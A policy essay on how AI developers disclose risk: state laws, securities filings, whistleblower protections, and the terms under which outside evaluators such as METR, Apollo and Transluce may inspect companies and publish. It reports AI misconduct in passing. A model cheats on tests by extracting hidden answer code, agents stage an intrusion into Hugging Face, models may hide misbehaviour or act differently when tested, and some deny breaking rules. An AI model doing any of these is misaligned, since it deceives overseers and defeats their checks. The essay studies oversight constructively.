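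Penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeated violations. At its August 2026 revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or nearly $2 billion for Anthropic at the same level of revenue. If disclosure would reveal a valuable method or invite a large lawsuit, the American fines alone are probably too small to persuade a company to disclose. Companies may comply for other reasons, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a case brought by a state attorney general.

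Governments can withdraw a legal duty too, although they have to do it in public. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Risk reports and outside evaluators

Anthropic, which has supported several of the state laws, now thinks they are too weak. In June 2026 it published a proposal, mainly for the US Congress, that would let the government block dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and proposes two further duties. Developers would regularly publish reports on their overall risk, not only on the models they release. They would also engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

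The proposed rules would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic opposes any federal law that overrides state safety laws unless that law is at least as strong as this proposal.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so that part would add little work. The list of catastrophic risks also includes AI that automates AI research, the subject of METR's November report, so a law on these lines would oblige Anthropic to write regularly about the speed-up in AI research. Whether readers learned anything would depend on how much Anthropic could redact.

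Professional standards would exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of the rest. A government or independent body could prevent this by assigning evaluators to companies.

There is good evidence from outside AI that assigning auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were far less likely to report that a polluting factory complied, and the factories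 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI system would deceive its overseers. Still, the result suggests that lawmakers should not let developers choose or pay their own evaluators.

### Disclosure through securities law

Another proposal would use financial regulation. Since the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts and describe their main risks. They do this in annual and quarterly reports, and in a form called an 8-K when something important happens. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that AI's risks come mainly from competition for profit, and that these reports are the right place to disclose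 them.

Under one proposal, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, would define which AI incidents are important enough to report, such as major outages or changes to safeguards. Companies would report these incidents on Form 8-K, much as they have had to report serious cyberattacks since 2023. Their annual reports would cover how they manage AI risk and which suppliers of models, chips and computing they depend on. The regulator would also prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI.

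The main obstacle is that large companies can stay private. A 2012 law raised the threshold at which a company has to file reports from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors. It also excluded most employees who hold shares from the count. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini points out that a company with 200 institutional shareholders could be worth $500 billion and still fall below the threshold. Moini would add thresholds based on measures such as valuation or revenue. A company that crossed one would have to file reports but would not have to list its shares on a stock exchange.

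The main advantage of this route is that it already works for thousands of companies. Auditors check their accounts, and investors can sue over false statements, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Audited figures could also show more reliably how much Anthropic spends on computing, for which outsiders now rely on unsourced press reports.

However, securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to investors, who can reasonably ignore harm to strangers unless it leads to lost sales or lawsuits for the company. Moini accepts that securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety, and Strauss and O'Reilly think that runaway superintelligence does not belong in company filings. Google's parent company has filed public reports for two decades, yet Google scored only 41 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have to file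 too, since both have taken the first steps towards selling shares. Their reports will probably reveal much more about their finances than about dangerous capabilities.

### Rules that generate evidence

In July 2025, twenty AI researchers and policy scholars set out how policy could produce evidence as well as reveal it. They wanted governments to encourage both developers and trusted outsiders to test AI systems before release. Testers would also publish the conditions of their work, including who paid, how much time and access they had, whether they could report unfavourable results and how the developer used the findings. Contracts between developers and evaluators often settle these points in private.

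The group thought that developers should disclose more to governments and especially to the public, since journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. It also wanted better monitoring after release. There was not yet a precise standard for who should report harm, what counts as harm, or who needs to be told. The state laws now set these rules for catastrophic incidents, but don't cover everyday harms such as fraud and privacy violations.

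They also recommended agreeing in advance which findings should lead to which responses, as governments already do for disasters. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could still agree on what to do if a test produced a particular result. None of the American state laws includes such a plan. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them.

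The group also warned against using computing power alone to decide who must report, because a model trained with less of it may be just as dangerous. California's law partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

### People who bring evidence out uninvited

A developer can break a disclosure law without anyone outside noticing, so enforcement depends heavily on people inside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This addresses a central complaint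 in Hilton and colleagues' letter, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

Under the rules, an employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and pass reports every quarter to all directors except those accused in them.

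But SB 53's whistleblower rights cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across alarming logs while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or to an evaluator like METR. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's act has none, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

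European law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who speak publicly after regulators have failed to act, or when the public is in imminent danger. Hilton and colleagues asked for something close to this. However, the European rules require a suspected breach of the law, while SB 53 does not.

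Outside researchers have less protection. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, a researcher often has to get past its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposes that companies promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. About 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the proposal.

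The proposal has made little progress in law. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the companies' control over their services caused the problem. The twenty researchers were still asking for a safe harbour in July 2025, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 created one. Researchers therefore still depend largely on each company's promises. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to certain data from very large online platforms, but not permission to attack a developer's model.

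A safe harbour would cost governments and companies unusually little, because outsiders would do the work at their own expense. Developers would also learn about flaws before criminals exploited them. Deciding who counts as acting in good faith would be difficult, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Requiring people to register in advance and report what they find would exclude most impostors, but it would also discourage some honest researchers.

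### Cost, vagueness and secrecy

The paperwork probably costs frontier developers little. They can satisfy SB 53's publication rules with a system card, and a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. The cost would rise if many states demanded separate audits. A single federal standard would solve that problem, provided it wasn't weaker than the laws it replaced. Losing trade secrets could cost far more than the paperwork, but all three states allow redactions to protect them.

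A more serious worry is that disclosure becomes a formality. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is better than taking the company's word, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law. Because the law lets developers write their own safety frameworks, a company could pass by following a weak one.

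The penalties make this worse, because California, New York and Illinois can all fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise as little as possible. Lawmakers could set minimum contents for frameworks, but as Cotra argues, there is no accepted way yet to measure some of the worst risks. The law could at least require an auditor to comment on the framework's quality.

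Critics also expect the reports to be too vague to use. A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The main reason is that the law requires "summaries" of risk assessments without specifying how much detail they need. A company might comply with a paragraph stating that it ran tests and found the risk acceptable. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office could define that phrase by listing what every report must include, starting with the tests, the effort behind them and the scores.

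SB 53 has two rules that make a vague report riskier for the developer. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that redacts a published document must also describe what it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and a court might later be able to check whether the developer was honest about its reason.

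Filings that only officials see are harder to defend because, even when secrecy is justified, the public has to trust that someone competent reads them and can act on them. In California, these filings go to an emergency-management office, which can pass incident reports to other parts of government but has no power under SB 53 to stop a training run.

In Illinois, even officials may see too little. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let auditors see unredacted material but allowed the developer to redact the audit report before sending it to the state. Officials need the full report to check the redactions.

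California's first public report on incidents is due in January 2027. It will contain only anonymous totals, so a low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that the definition excluded most incidents.

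## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

The first audits that Illinois requires are due in 2028. Until then, an American developer can mostly choose whether to give outside evaluators access, what to show them and what they may publish. The agreements evaluators have signed and the resulting reports are the best evidence on whether invited outsiders can speak freely.

Agreements with outside evaluators used to be strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information included the output of unreleased models, anything evaluators learned from using them, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator who found something alarming before a release therefore needed permission to disclose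 it and, if the contract was read literally, to disclose the restriction as well. OpenAI explained that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depended on an evaluator's results.

### METR's three investigations

METR got better terms in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have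 made them hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public version. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, though METR sent them a draft a week early and made minor edits. The companies removed some details that METR found interesting and that supported its main claims. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers can't tell how many cuts the companies made.

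A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, which was the weakest part of the arrangement. If a fifth company had taken part and left after reading an unwelcome private report, readers would not know. METR offered this option because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out shaky claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is a more serious limitation because it keeps readers from learning which company watches its agents most carefully.

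In June METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on terms closer to the old ones. Over a remote connection, it tested the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought and updated some of its earlier answers for the risk report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's write-up before METR could publish it.

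The result was still unflattering, because METR caught Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement, called the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust.

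METR says that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding gives little protection when the findings are bad enough that a company wants to block them.

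METR also described a problem that better publication terms would not have solved. It took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because a company that notices cheating would probably notice something worse. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think anyone can tell which by testing a model shortly before release, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

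Evaluators got a little of that access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A report based only on the original two days would have lacked those transcripts.

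Even with six days, they had too much material to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in the report that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which came out in August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledge that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

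Letting the evaluators publish their report did OpenAI considerable harm. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* credits the report with laying the groundwork for "the first great national panic over AI safety". This makes it hard to argue that evaluators can publish only what suits their hosts. However, the attack was already public, so OpenAI had less to gain from suppressing the report than if the attack had been secret.

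### The September pledges

In September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their developers. The paper argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. Much of the risk depends on the developer's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

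On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". Mint reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's move. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but it added two conditions that later caused most of the trouble: the two sides should agree on the scope of the work beforehand, and companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

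Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the letter.

The companies offered less in private negotiations than in their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure would probably reduce leaks, but staff are less likely to be candid when a colleague is watching. The limit on working elsewhere would also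 require more evaluators, who are already scarce, and make it harder for the same people to compare two companies.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters's sources are anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

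### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic's October agreement with METR was far more specific. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

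Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These are the best publication terms any frontier developer is known to have given an embedded evaluator.

METR belongs to the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish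 after the review.

A company can reasonably be cautious at first with an organisation it doesn't know, but under this system an evaluator's future access depends on whether the company liked working with it, so an evaluator that wants to move up a tier has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to qualify. Some of its criteria are already public. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators need suitable expertise and must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it.

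METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research came out in November, a month after the agreement, and showed how much a company can remove even without a veto. Anthropic cut the central evidence, partly because it feared teaching others how to go faster. That reason doesn't obviously fit any of the off-limits categories reported in the press, unless the speed-up comes from the models' architecture. Anthropic's full list may be longer, in which case the restrictions are broader than they seemed in October.

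### What OpenAI agreed to

In October OpenAI disclosed a small pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's project is the longest. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

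- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the company could detect it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code, datasets, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models among the things Apollo can see. But Apollo has this access only for the claims, models and periods both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

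Apollo's researchers can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although they can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that they must send any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

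Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour after training. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts and some safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and Transluce acknowledges that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

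Transluce controls its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limitation because the public has the least information about those models. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will get the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to this committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them.

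METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed in October. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when the agreements were announced.

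Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will be less useful to outsiders trying to judge those models' safety.

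The table compares the September pledges with the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | September pledges | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Like that of the risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
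| **Talking to staff** | Implied by an employee's access | Anthropic encourages it | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI provides |
| **Control of conclusions** | The evaluator | METR | Apollo | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models |
| **What the company can cut** | Sensitive information, in OpenAI's version | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
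| **What the evaluator can say about cuts** | Not specified | It can dispute them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions | It can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the pledge on access, but OpenAI's agreements do not, and critics said so at once. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

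OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because access can be deep within a narrow area. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects as useful work by credible organisations, but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Transluce hopes to get closer to such a check in early 2027, with a longer assessment that would also examine how test results affect release decisions.

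### The dispute with Apollo

None of the four organisations appears to have published a report under these agreements by early December. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo plans two reports but has announced no dates.

The scope of Apollo's project is already in dispute. Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the whole evaluation to part of the training of a single model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, outside experts thought this restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems do what their developers intend. Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

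Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at first. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, the transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and could ask for more. OpenAI did not specify what Meinke got wrong, and neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it is unclear exactly which limit Apollo objects to.

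How much Apollo can examine matters especially because it is testing the claim that models have never attempted subversion inside OpenAI. One clear example would refute that claim, but supporting it takes evidence from many models, teams and months. If Apollo can examine only part of one run and finds nothing, it has learned little about the rest. An inconclusive report would also be much less embarrassing for OpenAI than one that found subversion.

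The public quarrel is encouraging in one respect, because under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator could hardly have discussed the conditions of its work at all. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo has now used something like that right against OpenAI partway through the project.

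### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. Two of the three were in regular contact with outside safety researchers, and OpenAI and the fired researchers disagree about whether that contact broke the company's rules.

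Some facts are not in dispute. OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for this work, but says that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three then wrote to the company's board and safety committees, urging OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason.

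The reason for the dismissals is disputed. In a statement that The Indian Express printed in full, OpenAI accused the three of violating clear policies on sensitive information. It mentioned "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter, and denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

The researchers deny mishandling information and believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work. Korbak says OpenAI gave him a reason only orally and without details: how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had been promoting an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information,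 the news site that had published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model.

In an X post quoted by the Financial Express, Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email inbox. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. By her account, she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

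Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't fairly release. Or it may have treated ordinary contact with evaluators as misconduct because the people involved had become inconvenient. Scripps News notes that the company did not give more specific reasons, so outsiders have no detailed accusation to check.

The dismissals could make evaluations worse whichever account is right. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which logs are incomplete, which tests failed and which questions they have missed. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will say less to be safe. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. His evidence is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but such fear would not be surprising. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may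 work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz calls this request an early test of whether the company means to repair the damage.

Existing protections don't clearly cover these conversations. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies, but an evaluator under contract is not a government agency. SB 53 doesn't protect people who take their concerns to an evaluator either.

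The November agreements partly meet the researchers' request. An employee on Apollo's approved list at least knows that the company allows the conversation. But the company knows who is on the list, and formal conversations are recorded, so an employee with something damaging to say may prefer to stay off the list. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would make it easier for employees to speak candidly. The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to withdraw from METR. It has not done so, although the new project with METR is narrower than METR wanted.

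### Which terms matter most

Evaluators have published damaging findings even when a developer had the right to stop them. No frontier developer is publicly known to have blocked an evaluator's report outright since early 2026. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it omits any investigation that ended quietly. Companies could withdraw from METR's first risk report without public disclosure, and OpenAI's older contracts made their own terms confidential. Either arrangement could have hidden cases that would make the record less reassuring.

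Developers have mostly exercised their control before anyone writes a report, by choosing the evaluator, the model, the period and the records. They can also decide whether to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR supports her point by describing how it adjusted its work to preserve relationships even where it had no duty to do so. Money seems to matter less than access here, since Transluce refuses payment from OpenAI but still needs the company's permission to see anything.

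The most valuable contract term is therefore probably the right to follow the evidence beyond the original scope. The Hugging Face investigators got their fuller set of transcripts because they noticed gaps and OpenAI let them come back. A contract could make such access a right by requiring the developer to supply any record relevant to the question unless it gives a specific reason for refusing. Trade secrets would still be protected, because evaluators can read records without publishing them.

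If a developer won't agree to that, evaluators should at least be free to publish what they asked for and what the developer refused. Transluce has promised to do this. Publishing these requests doesn't reveal the developer's trade secrets, and it makes refusals harder to hide. In Grossman and Milgrom's model, listeners hold a company's silence against it only if they know that it has the evidence. A list of refused requests tells them this, but it has to be specific, because readers learn much more from a report that a company refused to show the monitoring records for a particular month than from a general note that some access was limited.

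Disputes over redactions need an independent reviewer, who could read the original text and rule on each contested cut. At present the developer decides what to redact and the evaluator may object, so readers have to guess who is right about material neither side can show them. Narrower categories for redaction won't remove every dispute, because the same material can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger, as it apparently was in METR's November report. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives part of the reviewer's role to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which is separate from the company's executives but still belongs to the organisation under examination. The committee can make sure that somebody besides the managers sees the full findings, but it can't give the public the evidence transparency that Cotra wants.

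Rival developers could also scrutinize each other, since they don't depend on each other's goodwill for their business. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic's models were reportedly more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests. But the proposed agreement would cover only models already on sale. It would not reveal what happens during training or inside either company, which is why evaluators asked to be embedded.

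Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes METR's daily access. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an authority that can act on what they find. METR has neither advantage, and no law requires Anthropic to renew the arrangement after a report it dislikes.

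## What economists and other academics have been given

Economists outside the companies have mostly received finished tables, not the access that METR got at Anthropic. They want the records behind those tables because official statistics are slow to show AI's effects on work. An office may start using a chatbot for translation months before it decides not to replace a departing translator, and only that decision affects the employment figures. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that employment statistics in Britain and the United States showed little sign of AI, and that advertisements for software engineers were rising. METR's Joel Becker cautioned that such statistics describe the economy as it was some months earlier, while much of AI's progress in software engineering was only a few months old.

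A developer's logs show which tasks people bring to a model and how much of each task they hand over, but not whether the answer was useful, whether the user's employer then hired fewer people, or what the user would have done without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* therefore presents usage data as a complement to laboratory studies, which cover narrow fields, and to government statistics, which are coarse.

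### What Anthropic and OpenAI have released

The fullest public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic started in February 2025. For the January 2026 edition, the company took a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic explains that Claude then answered set questions about the anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude had completed it. The Index also matches conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic's analysts work with the totals and don't read the conversations.

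The first edition's best-known figure was that 57% of use was "augmentation", in which a person works with Claude, and 43% was "automation", in which Claude does the task. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) quotes Jack Clark warning that the distinction is subtle. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts that as automation, though others might reasonably call it augmentation. The split is therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for measuring how much work AI has taken over.

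In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic added a comparison of countries, and found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the working-age population would suggest, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in the January edition, API requests succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of the time on tasks of more than five hours. Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. Allowing for failures cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for tasks that AI can't speed up cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result so much less impressive than its earlier one. But Claude judged its own success from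 the transcript, where it couldn't see whether the code still worked a week later.

The June 2026 edition seems to be the latest, since in November Anthropic's page for the Index still gave 26 June as the date of its last update. Earlier editions relied on samples from a single week, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day. It found, for example, that a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in its ordinary chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, a difference that could hardly show up in employment statistics.

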